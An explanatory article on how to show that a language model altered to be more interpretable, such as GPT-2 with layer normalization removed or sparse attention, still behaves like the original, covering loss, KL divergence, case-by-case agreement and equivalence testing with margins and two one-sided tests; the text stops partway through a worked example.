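# Showing That a Model Behaves the Same After It Is Altered to Be Interpretable

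## What is changed to make a model interpretable, and what "same behaviour" can mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out, component by component, how a neural network arrives at its outputs. This is hard in large language models because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and almost every component influences almost every later one. Some researchers build better tools for examining the network as it is. Others change the network by removing a component that gets in the way of the analysis, cutting most of the connections, or routing the computation through a new layer of named units. The network is called the original model before such a change and the altered model after it.

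Altering a network to make it interpretable produces a different network, so papers that do this usually also claim that its behaviour has stayed the same. Often the only evidence is that the average prediction error on a set of test text has barely changed. How well this supports the claim depends on what the error measures and what the altered model will be used for.

### The model as a function

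A language model takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program writes text by drawing one token from this distribution, appending it and running the model again, so everything a chatbot writes comes from this one function. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines a language model the same way, as a function from finite strings to one score per symbol, and calls any subset of the possible inputs a task. The definition does not include the model's weights, so two networks with different internals can be the same function.

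Suppose the next word in the real text is "all". The loss at that position is −ln 0.44 = 0.82 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the word were "that", the loss would be −ln 0.08 = 2.53. A model's loss is the average over all positions in the test text, and lower is better; if those two positions were the whole test, it would be 1.67. Differences in loss correspond to ratios of probability, so a rise of 0.03 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual next tokens has fallen by about 3 per cent.

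Now suppose an alteration swaps two of the probabilities, so that "the" gets 0.15 and "your" gets 0.33. If the real next word is "all", the loss at this position is still 0.82, although the prediction has changed. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this change. For an original distribution P and an altered distribution Q, it is the sum, over all tokens w, of P(w) ln[P(w)/Q(w)]. Here "all" and "that" contribute nothing, and the other two give 0.33 ln(0.33/0.15) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.33) = 0.14 nats.

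KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Differences at separate positions therefore can't cancel when averaged, as differences in loss can. If an altered model's loss is half a nat higher on one token and half a nat lower on the next, its average loss is unchanged, but the average KL divergence is still positive. KL divergence can also be computed from the two models without knowing the correct answer. Its value generally depends on which distribution comes first, though not in the example, which is a plain swap. Here the original always comes first.

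Both quantities are averages over a sample of text, and another sample would give a slightly different result. Suppose researchers run both models on 400 documents and find that the altered model's loss is 0.020 nats higher on average, with the difference having a standard deviation of 0.10 nats across documents. The standard error is 0.10/√400 = 0.005, and the 95% confidence interval is 0.020 ± 1.96 × 0.005, or 0.010 to 0.030. If the researchers repeated this with many samples, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the true difference.

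A null hypothesis is the statement that a statistical test tries to reject. If it is "the true difference is zero", a test on the 400 documents rejects it, because zero lies outside the interval. With 25 documents and the same mean and spread, the interval runs from roughly −0.02 to 0.06, so the test no longer rejects the null hypothesis, even though the models are no more alike. Researchers who take "no significant difference" as a sign of sameness are therefore more likely to find it when they use less data.

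The solution is to reverse the null hypothesis. In a footnote, Sun and Toneva start from the null hypothesis that two models do *not* share an interpretation, and reject it only if the data give enough evidence against it. They use a 95% interval, but it is based on only 20 resamplings of the data.

### Five kinds of alteration

Sorting alterations by their effect on the function the model computes is more useful than sorting them by their effect on its architecture, and it gives five kinds.

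- Exact rewriting of the weights leaves the function alone: renumbering a layer's hidden units, the example in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (2026), or multiplying an attention head's query and key matrices into one, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), changes the description of the computation and none of its results.
- Replacing a component and fine-tuning breaks the function and then trains most of the damage away, as when Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, put a fixed number in place of the varying one by which layer normalization divides a model's internal activations.
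- Training towards sparsity under a loss limit lets the function move anywhere the limit permits; Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, removed attention connections in this way.
- Inserting a sparse dictionary or a concept layer sends the computation through an approximation of itself, and the later layers lose whatever the approximation leaves out.
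- Training a separate interpretable partner leaves the original untouched and adds a second function beside it, like the mostly-zero-weight network that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, coupled to an ordinary one.

Some methods are hard to classify. Layer normalization belongs partly to each of the first two kinds, because its centring, scale and bias fold exactly into the neighbouring weights but its division does not. A sparse autoencoder, the most common type of sparse dictionary, is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Researchers normally train it on a frozen model and use it only to interpret the activations, so there is no altered model to compare with the original. Sameness becomes a question only when they feed the reconstruction back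 into the computation.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such designs, also classifies a method as intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. Two of its examples show the trade-offs. Codebook features replace hidden states with sparse combinations of vectors from a learned list. CB-LLM makes predictions from named concepts, plus an unlabelled side channel for whatever the concepts miss. This channel is meant to protect performance, but the named concepts don't describe the information that passes through it.

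Fine-tuning changes a model even if no component has been altered. A careful study therefore includes a fine-tuned control, the original model given the same extra training without the alteration. Scale is another limitation, since the survey finds that most intrinsically interpretable designs have been tested only at small or moderate size, and the largest model in the sparse-attention work has 7 billion parameters.

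### Stand-in or replacement

People who study an altered model for its own sake, as one more example of a language model, don't need to claim that it is equivalent to the original. The claim is necessary in two situations, and the requirements differ between them.

An altered model can serve as a stand-in for the original or as a replacement. Researchers study a stand-in because it is easier to read, then draw conclusions about the original, which is the model people use. Baroni and colleagues offer their models for this purpose among others, but "with caution", since the internals are similar and not identical. A replacement runs in place of the original, perhaps because a hospital or a court wants a system whose reasoning it can inspect. Some alterations suit only one of these uses. Weight-sparse networks, for example, need 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of ordinary networks of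 comparable capability, so for now they are poor candidates for deployment.

A replacement may be better than the original. Its users want non-inferiority, meaning that it is not worse by more than a tolerable amount. A stand-in has to match the original's mistakes as well, because an altered model that no longer makes some arithmetic mistake can't be used to explain why the original makes it. A replacement can also compute its answers in a new way, as a model with a concept layer is designed to do. A stand-in that did this would not show how the original computes its answers.

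### Four levels of sameness

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) sorts similarity measures by how much of a model they compare: its overall score, its individual answers, its probabilities, or its internal activations. The survey covers classifiers, but its categories also apply to language models, because predicting the next token is classification with a very large number of classes. The categories suggest four levels at which two models can be the same.

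The lowest is equal average performance: the same loss, or the same accuracy on a benchmark. This compares one number with one number.

The next sense of "same behaviour" is agreement on each case. Two models that each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly may fail on the same 200 questions, or on two sets of 200 with no overlap. The share of questions on which exactly one of them is right, here called churn, can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 40 per cent even though their accuracy is equal. (Klabunde and colleagues use the word for any difference in answers, including two different wrong ones.) Zero churn guarantees equal accuracy but not equal loss, because two models can both rank "all" as the most likely next word while one gives it a probability of 0.44 and the other 0.90. Text sampled from them will then look quite different.

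The third level is equal output distributions on all inputs, which also implies equal loss and equal answers. *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* defines behavioural equivalence this way, treating two settings of the weights as equivalent if they induce the same predictive behaviour. No test can cover all inputs, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different inputs of only ten tokens. Experiments instead estimate an average distance between output distributions over a sample of inputs.

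The paper also allows a weaker definition, under which the models may differ on inputs that the input distribution never produces. This change is harmless for the mathematics but may not be for safety, since an attacker can type a phrase that never appears in ordinary text. Even without an attacker, high similarity on one set of inputs may only mean that those inputs were easy, as Klabunde and colleagues point out.

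Equal internal mechanism is the last level, and tests of behaviour alone cannot establish it. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs follow exactly the same law for every input at a given delay. No number of input–output trials at that delay can distinguish them, but recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The paper also gives a less exact example from trained models, comparing ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. In one run, a single attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) was enough to carry the answer to a task, while in another the smallest sufficient set had five heads. The two runs scored 99 and 97 per cent on the task.

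A match at this level does not always imply a match at the other three. If "same mechanism" means the same computation at every step, equal outputs follow, but researchers often mean only the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva found that Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B share an interpretation on the task of completing sentences like "John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". The two models are from the same family but differ more than fifteenfold in size, so they would not be expected to have the same loss. Anyone who claims equal mechanism therefore has to specify the level of detail and the task.

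| Level | Typical measure | A claim that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average performance | Difference in loss or accuracy | The alteration cost little capability overall |
| Agreement on each case | Churn | Users of the original will get the same answers right and wrong |
| Equal output distributions on all inputs | KL divergence on a sample; proof for all inputs | The altered model will do what the original does on inputs nobody tried |
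| Equal internal mechanism | Interventions on components | The explanation found in the altered model is true of the original |

### Four views of what counts as proof

People who alter models, or who rely on altered ones, disagree about what evidence is needed to show that behaviour is the same. One view is that an almost unchanged average loss is enough, and the work on layer normalization and on sparse attention relies heavily on it. A second view, from statistics and drug testing, is that researchers must fix an equivalence margin (the largest difference that would still not matter) before they see any data, and then show that the true difference is smaller. A third view rejects comparing averages and asks for agreement case by case. A fourth is that the case for sameness should rest mainly on how the alteration works or on a proof, rather than on testing.

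These views do not correspond one to one with the levels. Requiring agreement on each case determines which quantity to compare, whereas requiring a margin sets how strong the evidence must be, and researchers can apply a margin to loss, churn or KL divergence.

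## The view that an almost unchanged average loss is enough

Average loss has several advantages as a measure of behaviour. A benchmark might count a model's right answers to a thousand questions, whereas a loss test scores the model's prediction of every token in a text. Baroni and colleagues scored each model on 10.2 million tokens in their largest tests. Predicting those tokens takes spelling, grammar, factual knowledge and some arithmetic, so damage to any skill that comes up often in text should raise the loss. The test is also easy to run, because the text itself supplies the right answers and the model only has to process it once.

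A mathematical argument also supports this view, but only for test text that the original model generated. On such text, if the original model's distribution at some position is P and the altered model's is Q, the altered model's expected loss there is higher by exactly KL(P‖Q), so equal expected loss means equal predictions. But researchers nearly always test on text that people wrote. If that text follows a distribution H, the difference in expected loss is KL(H‖Q) − KL(H‖P), which is zero whenever the two divergences are equal, even if P and Q differ.

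Loss also tracks what a model can do. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, put this strongly: as long as the pretraining data stay the same, models with equal loss have similar capabilities, whatever their size, architecture or training settings. They took the principle from earlier work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues and checked it on models of 4 to 134 million parameters, with the normalization layers either before or after each block. When they plotted accuracy on several simple tasks against loss, both designs fell on one trend. Moving a normalization layer is not far from removing one, so this is relevant support. Some people would lean on loss even more heavily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposing it as a metric for comparing different developers' models. (Perplexity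 is the exponential of the loss.)

Lourie and colleagues warn, however, that the principle fails when the data changes, as it does when a model is fine-tuned on a different mix of text. Loss on ordinary text also misses much of what a model learns after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls pretraining loss "an excellent research tool" but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code, solve science problems and act as assistants. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much capabilities can improve without a change in loss. Among open-weight reasoning models, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52 per cent as fast at a fixed base-model perplexity as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35 to 75 per cent). GPT-2, the subject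 of the layer-normalization study, never went through reinforcement learning, but a chatbot would have. Altering a chatbot could therefore make it a worse assistant without changing its loss on web text.

### Removing layer normalization from GPT-2

GPT-2 is a family of four language models that OpenAI released in 2019, from Small (124 million parameters) to XL (1.5 billion). At each position in the text, layer normalization takes the list of numbers x that represents that position, subtracts their mean μ, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies by learned weights γ and adds learned offsets β:

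LN(x) = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

Baroni and colleagues replaced σ with a constant, the average standard deviation over all positions in a batch of training text.

Making every replacement at once damages the model irreparably, so the researchers made them one at a time while fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training data. In GPT-2 Small, they split the normalization in each of the 12 layers into three parts, one for the feed-forward block, one for attention's queries and keys, and one for its values. Including the last normalization before the output, there were 37 replacements. They started at step 20, made one replacement every two or three steps, finished at step 104 and kept training until step 300, with about half a million tokens per step. The loss typically jumped after a replacement and then came back down. An extra training penalty pushed the standard deviations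 at different positions towards a common value, so that replacing them with a constant would cause less error.

For the fine-tuned control, Baroni and colleagues trained a second copy of each model for the same number of steps and with the same learning-rate schedule, but left its normalization in place. They trained the control without the extra penalty, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of removing normalization. They then measured the loss of all three versions on OpenWebText, The Pile, and a filtered version of The Pile. The Pile is much more varied than OpenWebText and includes code and legal documents.

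| Model | Test text | Original | Fine-tuned control | Without LayerNorm | Change from original | Change from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | OpenWebText | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | −0.021 | +0.067 |
| Small | The Pile | 2.845 | 2.851 | 2.885 | +0.040 | +0.034 |
| Small | The Pile, filtered | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | +0.086 | +0.065 |
| Medium | OpenWebText | 2.814 | 2.739 | 2.764 | −0.050 | +0.025 |
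| Medium | The Pile | 2.516 | 2.575 | 2.658 | +0.142 | +0.083 |
| Medium | The Pile, filtered | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | +0.096 | +0.063 |
| Large | OpenWebText | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | −0.024 | +0.014 |
| Large | The Pile | 2.532 | 2.623 | 2.750 | +0.218 | +0.127 |
| Large | The Pile, filtered | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | +0.081 | +0.009 |
| XL | OpenWebText | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | −0.052 | +0.025 |
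| XL | The Pile | 2.44 | 2.47 | 130.22 | +127.78 | +127.75 |
| XL | The Pile, filtered | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | +0.025 | +0.017 |

### The verdict depends on the comparison

Whether removing layer normalization made GPT-2 Small worse depends on the comparison model and the text. On OpenWebText, the altered model's average loss is 0.021 nats lower than the original's but 0.067 nats higher than the fine-tuned control's. On The Pile, its loss is 0.040 nats higher than the original's.

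The control's scores explain the discrepancy. At every size, fine-tuning alone lowered the loss on OpenWebText and slightly raised it on The Pile. The altered models get the same reduction on OpenWebText from the same training, and at all four sizes it is larger than the increase caused by removing layer normalization. A researcher who had compared the altered model only with the original, and only on OpenWebText, would have concluded that GPT-2 performs better without layer normalization.

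The right comparison depends on the claim. To find out whether a trained language model still needs layer normalization, one should compare the altered model with the control, since the two differ in little else. Someone who wants a stand-in for GPT-2 should compare the altered model with the original, which never had the extra training. On the filtered Pile, GPT-2 Large without layer normalization has a loss 0.081 nats higher than the original but only 0.009 higher than the control, so about nine tenths of the increase came from the fine-tuning. The small gap from the control supports the claim that normalization is dispensable, but it doesn't make the altered model a closer stand-in for the original.

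The published loss differences are easy to misread. In the paper's table, Baroni and colleagues put a difference in brackets after each altered model's loss, measured from the original or the control, whichever had the lower loss. This is the stricter choice, but it means the differences are measured from the control on OpenWebText and from the original on The Pile. In a forum summary, they list only the control and the altered model but keep the filtered Pile differences, which are measured from the original. For the Large model, the summary gives 2.5074 for the control and 2.5159 for the altered model with "[+0.0812]" beside it, although these two losses differ by 0.0085.

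The gap to the control stayed roughly constant with longer training, although the researchers had expected it to close. They concluded that layer normalization gives a small benefit that further fine-tuning can't replace.

### Three sequences out of 10,000

On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without layer normalization has a mean loss of 130.22, against 2.44 for the original. This is far worse than the loss of ln 50,257 ≈ 10.8 that a model would get by giving every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability.

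On nearly all of the text, the altered model's loss is close to the original's. The median loss per token is 1.09, against 1.01 for the original, and the range that covers 99.9 per cent of tokens reaches 48.6, against 43.0. Baroni and colleagues traced the enormous mean to three sequences out of 10,000, which contain a court opinion, a program in the Go language and a C++ header file. In each, the very high losses begin where a line break is followed by a form feed, a tab or another line break, combinations that the fine-tuning text did not contain. In the Go program the loss stays below 52 nats until the line "func init()", then jumps to about 600,000. Elsewhere it reaches 5 million. The three sequences, each about a thousand tokens long, make up 0.03 per cent of the test, so their loss has to average roughly 420,000 nats per token to raise the mean to 130.

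Unfamiliar characters can't be the whole explanation, because the control was trained on the same text and scored 2.47. The alteration probably accounts for the size of the errors. Normal final layer normalization rescales every position, which limits the range of the scores that the model converts to probabilities, however large its activations become. With a constant in its place, activations a thousand times too large produce scores a thousand times too large, and the model gives nearly all its probability to one wrong token.

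When Baroni and colleagues noticed the extreme losses, they compared a million samples of The Pile with OpenWebText and listed the tokens that appeared only in The Pile. The most common were tabs, with 4.3 million occurrences, followed by double line breaks. They then built a test set of 10,000 sequences with none of the listed tokens. On this filtered text, the altered XL model's loss is 0.025 nats higher than the original's. The abstract's figure of "+0.03" could be this difference, rounded, or the gap to the control on OpenWebText, which is also 0.025. On the unfiltered text, the difference from the original is +128.

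The filter has a reasonable purpose. OpenWebText and The Pile format their documents differently, and three sequences can move the mean by 128 nats, which makes it a poor summary of the other 9,997. The researchers also printed the unfiltered result in the same table. But they chose the filter after seeing the failure, and it removes the kind of input on which the altered model fails. Tabs and blank lines are common in source code, so the unfiltered figure, which the abstract leaves out, would matter more to anyone who planned to run the altered model on programs. Among the smaller models, the filter shrank the gap to the original for Medium and Large but doubled it for Small.

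An appendix to the paper comes closest to a statistical test. On 1,000 sequences of filtered text, GPT-2 XL has a loss of 2.542 (95% interval 2.534 to 2.550), the control 2.540 (2.532 to 2.548) and the altered model 2.568 (2.560 to 2.576). The altered model's loss is 0.026 higher than GPT-2 XL's, with an interval from about 0.015 to 0.037 if the two estimates are treated as independent. Baroni and colleagues call this increase "small but statistically significant". The intervals support "statistically significant", but "small" is their own judgement, since they had not fixed a margin that would define it.

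They also found no significant difference in loss between the original and the control, but the sample may have been too small to show one. In the main table, which uses many more tokens, the control's loss is 0.008 nats higher on the same kind of text.

The altered models made different, overconfident predictions even where their loss hardly changed. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the output distribution, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats. That drop is more than three times as large as any change in the model's loss on OpenWebText or the filtered Pile.

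Baroni, Khara and colleagues later toned down their conclusion. The 2025 abstract states that layer normalization "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, the version for the 2026 ICLR conference, calls it "not essential at inference to maintain comparable performance in these models", which fits the results better. The later version kept the headline figure of +0.03. In their conference slides, they added an evaluation on standard benchmarks, described the altered models' performance as closely matching the original's, and left the cause of the overconfidence as an open question.

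### A loss limit that is also the training target

Draye and colleagues built the requirement of unchanged loss into training. In an ordinary transformer, each token draws some information from every earlier token, in proportions that the attention mechanism computes. They put a gate on each of these connections, or edges. The gate between tokens i and j opens with a probability that depends on the same query and key vectors that attention already uses, and a closed gate sets the connection to exactly zero. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates, subject to the constraint that the average loss stays at or below a limit τ.

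A multiplier λ enforces the limit. The training objective is the number of open gates plus λ times (loss − τ). λ grows while the loss is above τ, which shifts training toward better prediction, and shrinks while the loss is below τ, which lets training close more gates. The researchers set the limit at 3.50 for GPT-2 Small, whose original loss was 3.48 on passages of 64 tokens, and at 2.29 for OLMo-7B, an openly documented model with 7 billion parameters, whose original loss was 2.25. Both models finished within 0.01 of their limits, with only 0.22 per cent of attention edges active in GPT-2 and 0.44 per cent in OLMo.

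This limit closely resembles an equivalence margin. The researchers set it before training, at 0.02 nats for one model and 0.04 for the other, and the result stayed close to it. No other study in this section comes as close to setting a margin. But they treated the limit, τ, as a setting that trades performance against sparsity and training speed (a looser limit makes training much faster), and gave no argument that a difference of 0.04 nats is too small to matter.

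The limit on average loss also steers training, so meeting it is weaker evidence that the model behaves the same. An optimizer rewarded for closing gates will let the loss rise to the limit, so the final loss reflects the limit more than the effect of sparsity. The optimizer will also close the gates that raise average loss least when closed, and those may well serve rare behaviour. An allowance of 0.02 nats lets predictions become 2 nats worse on one token in a hundred, or 20 nats worse on one in a thousand, and worse still if predictions improve elsewhere. A loss test on similar text can't reveal such damage, because the model has already been trained to pass it.

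Draye and colleagues took two steps that partly answer this worry. During training, they added a term for the KL divergence between the original and sparse models, which penalizes changed predictions even when the average loss is the same. They do not report the final divergence, although it would have been more informative than the loss. They also tested the sparse OLMo on some of the benchmarks that OLMo's developers had used for the original. They chart the scores and conclude that the model "largely retains" the original's performance, but they give no threshold for how much it had to retain.

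Neither of the two main experiments has a fine-tuned control. The layer-normalization study suggests that this matters, at least for GPT-2, because 300 steps of ordinary training on OpenWebText lowered the Small model's loss by 0.088. Draye and colleagues trained the same model on the same text for 1.2 million steps, though smaller ones. A control would probably have ended with a loss below 3.48, in which case sparse attention raises the loss by more than 0.02 nats. A preliminary experiment on long documents does have a fine-tuned control. The researchers fine-tuned a dense and a sparse version of LLaMA 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, on the same 5 billion tokens, then tested whether each could retrieve a fact or a passkey buried in a long text. The dense version scored 0.918 and 0.925 on the two tasks, and the sparse version scored 0.919 and 0.922. These results are the paper's most convincing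 evidence of preserved behaviour, because the tasks test a specific skill that depends on attention and the two models had equal training. However, there are only two tasks, and the paper gives no intervals for the scores.

### How other papers report small changes

Other work on interpretable models follows much the same pattern. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024), the precursor of the GPT-2 study, claims "similar performance" for GPT-2 Small. The evidence is that loss rose by about 0.05 nats and accuracy fell by half a percentage point on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday common sense.

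*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) extends the method to a GPT-2-sized model with a different attention function. It replaces all 25 normalization layers over 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, on about 1.3 billion tokens, and reports a loss "only +0.0087" above the original model's. On another collection of text, the altered model did better than the original. The paper notes that one comparison rests on a single run and that the extra fine-tuning may explain part of the gain, and it makes no claim about generalization. The same caution applies to the +0.0087, because without a control nobody can tell how much the extra training offset the loss added by replacing the layers. The paper then folds the constants into the neighbouring weights, which should change nothing, and checks this step far more strictly, by comparing individual output scores and confirming that the top prediction always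 agreed.

*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes a gentler procedure, which gradually replaces normalization with a fixed rescaling during training. The summary of its results mentions "small loss increases in the tested regimes" but gives no number. Unlike the procedure of Baroni and colleagues, this one keeps the final normalization layer to stabilize the scale of the outputs. If the explanation above for the losses in the millions is right, keeping that layer should prevent them.

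In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) state more directly how much interpretability raises the loss. They designed a small model (29 million parameters) that keeps the contributions of attention and the feed-forward layers in separate streams. The most interpretable setting raises the loss by 8 per cent over a dense baseline, and the one they recommend raises it by 2.5 per cent. Percentages make such increases look smaller than they are. On a loss of 3 nats, 2.5 per cent is 0.075 nats, about three times the headline figure for GPT-2 XL.

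| Study | Change in loss | Wording | Margin | Interval or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heimersheim | About 0.05 nats worse | "similar performance" | None | None with the headline figure |
| Baroni and colleagues | +0.03 nats (GPT-2 XL) | "only a small increase" | None | 95% intervals in an appendix, for GPT-2 XL |
| Draye and colleagues | About +0.02 and +0.04 nats | "without sacrificing performance" | A loss limit, also the training target | None for the loss |
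| *Gated Normalization Removal* | No figure in the summary | "small loss increases" | None | None in the summary |
| Kerce and Fox | +2.5% or +8% | "costs only 2.5%" | None | None with the headline figure |
| *Towards Verifiable Transformers* | +0.0087 nats | "only +0.0087" | None | None with the headline figure |

These reports rely mostly on words like "small", "similar" and "only" to describe the change. The words may well be justified, but readers can't check them because none of the reports specifies how large a change would be too large to describe this way.

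### What a small change in loss establishes

A small change in loss is still good evidence that an alteration has not done broad damage. For scale, the fine-tuned controls for GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL have losses of 2.624 and 2.480 on OpenWebText, a gap of 0.144 nats. XL without layer normalization scores 2.505, so the removal erased a little over a sixth of XL's advantage over Large. On text like its training text, it still predicts much better than Large. Baroni and colleagues have strong support for their more modest conclusion, that models of this kind can do without layer normalization and still predict ordinary web text nearly as well. That conclusion covers only equal average performance, the lowest of the four levels of sameness, and only on ordinary web text.

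## The view that equivalence must be shown within a margin fixed beforehand

Statisticians who work on drug trials would not accept "only a small increase" as a finding unless someone had fixed an equivalence margin beforehand. Papers about language models rarely include one, even outside interpretability. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, and none of them stated a margin in advance. (Compression makes a model cheaper to run, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits.)

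Instead of fixing a margin, researchers often run a significance test and conclude that there is no difference if the result is nonsignificant. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them drew this conclusion from a nonsignificant result. As the earlier example with 25 documents showed, such a result may mean only that the sample was too small.

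Data can rule out differences larger than a given margin, but no test can establish that a difference is exactly zero, because every confidence interval contains values other than zero. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is therefore that the difference is at least as large as the margin, so a study that is too small or noisy fails to show equivalence.

### Two one-sided tests

Let δ be the true difference in average loss between the altered model and the original, and Δ the equivalence margin. The null hypothesis H₀ and the alternative H₁ are:

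H₀: δ ≤ −Δ or δ ≥ Δ

H₁: −Δ < δ < Δ

The standard procedure comes from Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, split the null hypothesis into its two halves and tested each with an ordinary one-sided t test, which is why the procedure goes by the name of two one-sided tests, or TOST. If d is the observed mean difference and SE its standard error, the two statistics are:

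t₁ = (d + Δ)/SE

t₂ = (Δ − d)/SE

The first is the distance from the lower limit up to the observed difference, and the second is the distance from the observed difference up to the upper limit, both in standard errors. Researchers may declare equivalence only if both are at least c, the cut-off that a t statistic exceeds by chance 5 per cent of the time. The cut-off depends on the degrees of freedom, which measure how much data the estimate of the spread is based on (n − 1 for n document-by-document differences). It is 1.81 at 10 degrees of freedom and about 1.645 in large samples.

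The same rule can be written as an interval. Rearranging t₁ > c gives d − c·SE > −Δ, and rearranging t₂ > c gives d + c·SE < Δ. Both hold exactly when the interval d ± c·SE lies between −Δ and Δ. This interval is the 90% confidence interval, since it leaves out 5% at each end. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) recommends publishing it alongside the margin, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the margin.

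Using a 90% interval, or equivalently two tests at 5 per cent each, keeps the rate of false declarations of equivalence at or below 5 per cent without any correction. Suppose the true difference is exactly Δ. The test against the upper limit then wrongly rejects in 5 per cent of studies. A study declares equivalence only if the other test also rejects, so at most 5 per cent of studies do so falsely. The same argument applies at −Δ, and the two error rates don't add up because the true difference can't be at both limits at once.

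A correction is necessary in the opposite case, when one significant result among several tests is enough. A team that runs 20 independent tests at 5 per cent and announces a difference if any of them is significant has a 64 per cent chance of a false alarm when no differences exist. Berger and Senn (2014) give the technical names in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn*. TOST is an intersection-union test, whereas the search through 20 tests follows the union-intersection method, which needs a stricter significance level for each test.

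Non-inferiority requires only the test against the upper limit, because a higher loss is worse, so the interval can extend any distance below zero. GPT-2 Medium without layer normalization had a loss 0.050 nats lower than the original's on OpenWebText. With a margin of 0.02, this result would favour non-inferiority, which is enough for a replacement, but count against equivalence, which is required for a stand-in.

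### The power approach

Before TOST, drug researchers used a method called the power approach, which resembles today's habit of relying on nonsignificant differences. They first tested the hypothesis of no difference at the 5 per cent level. If the result was significant, they did not conclude that the drugs were equivalent. If it was not, they estimated the test's power, the probability that it would have detected a difference as large as the margin, and declared equivalence if that was at least 80 per cent. This is better than relying on nonsignificance alone because it disqualifies very small studies, but Schuirmann showed that it still gives absurd results.

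His example has a margin of 20 units and 10 degrees of freedom, about what a trial gives when 12 people take both drugs. Suppose the observed difference is 10 and its standard error is 6. The ordinary t statistic is 10/6 = 1.67, below the two-sided cut-off of 2.23, so the difference is not significant. The estimated power is also sufficient, because it is at least 80% when the standard error is 6.44 or less. The drugs therefore pass the power approach, but they fail TOST because the 90% interval is 10 ± 1.81 × 6, or about −0.9 to 20.9, which extends beyond the margin.

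Now suppose a more precise study finds the same difference of 10 with a standard error of 2. The t statistic is 5, so the difference is significant and the drugs fail the power approach, which they passed in the less precise study. They pass TOST because the interval, from 6.4 to 13.6, lies within the margin. As precision improves, the power approach requires the observed difference to be closer to zero, and with perfect precision it would have to be exactly zero. TOST allows a wider range of observed differences as precision improves, up to the full margin.

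The power approach can also be too strict with imprecise studies. In this example, it passes no result when the standard error is above 6.44, not even an observed difference of zero. TOST can still pass a result with a standard error of up to 11.04.

Schuirmann then calculated how often each method declares equivalence when the true difference is as large as the margin. For the power approach, this error rate depends on the precision of the study. Its peak rises with the degrees of freedom, from 0.060 at 10 to 0.096 at 40 and 0.119 at 100, and continues towards 0.20. Many users wrongly believed that the rate was 5 per cent, the level of their significance test, and others wrongly believed it was 20 per cent, the complement of the required power. The rate for TOST never exceeds the chosen 0.05.

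In very precise studies the power approach is instead too strict. With 40 degrees of freedom and a margin of eight standard errors, it accepts identical drugs as equivalent 95 per cent of the time but almost never accepts drugs whose difference is 60 per cent of the margin. This matters more for language models. Researchers can score them on millions of tokens and detect differences far too small to be important, so a rule that treats every detectable difference as a failure would penalize thorough testing.

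Imprecise studies seldom pass TOST. If the margin is only two standard errors, even identical drugs pass less than a quarter of the time. Hauck and Anderson had proposed a more powerful test, whose p-value is the difference between the p-values of the two one-sided tests. Schuirmann imagined a study in which those were 0.44 and 0.40, so it could not rule out a large difference in either direction. Hauck and Anderson's test would give p = 0.04, and the study would count as showing equivalence. He objected that "there is such a thing as an inadequate study", and that such a study should have no chance of passing.

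### A worked example with loss

In an example with invented numbers, researchers fix a margin of 0.02 nats, then score the original and altered models on the same documents. For each document, they subtract the original model's loss from the altered model's. The differences average 0.012 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.15 nats.

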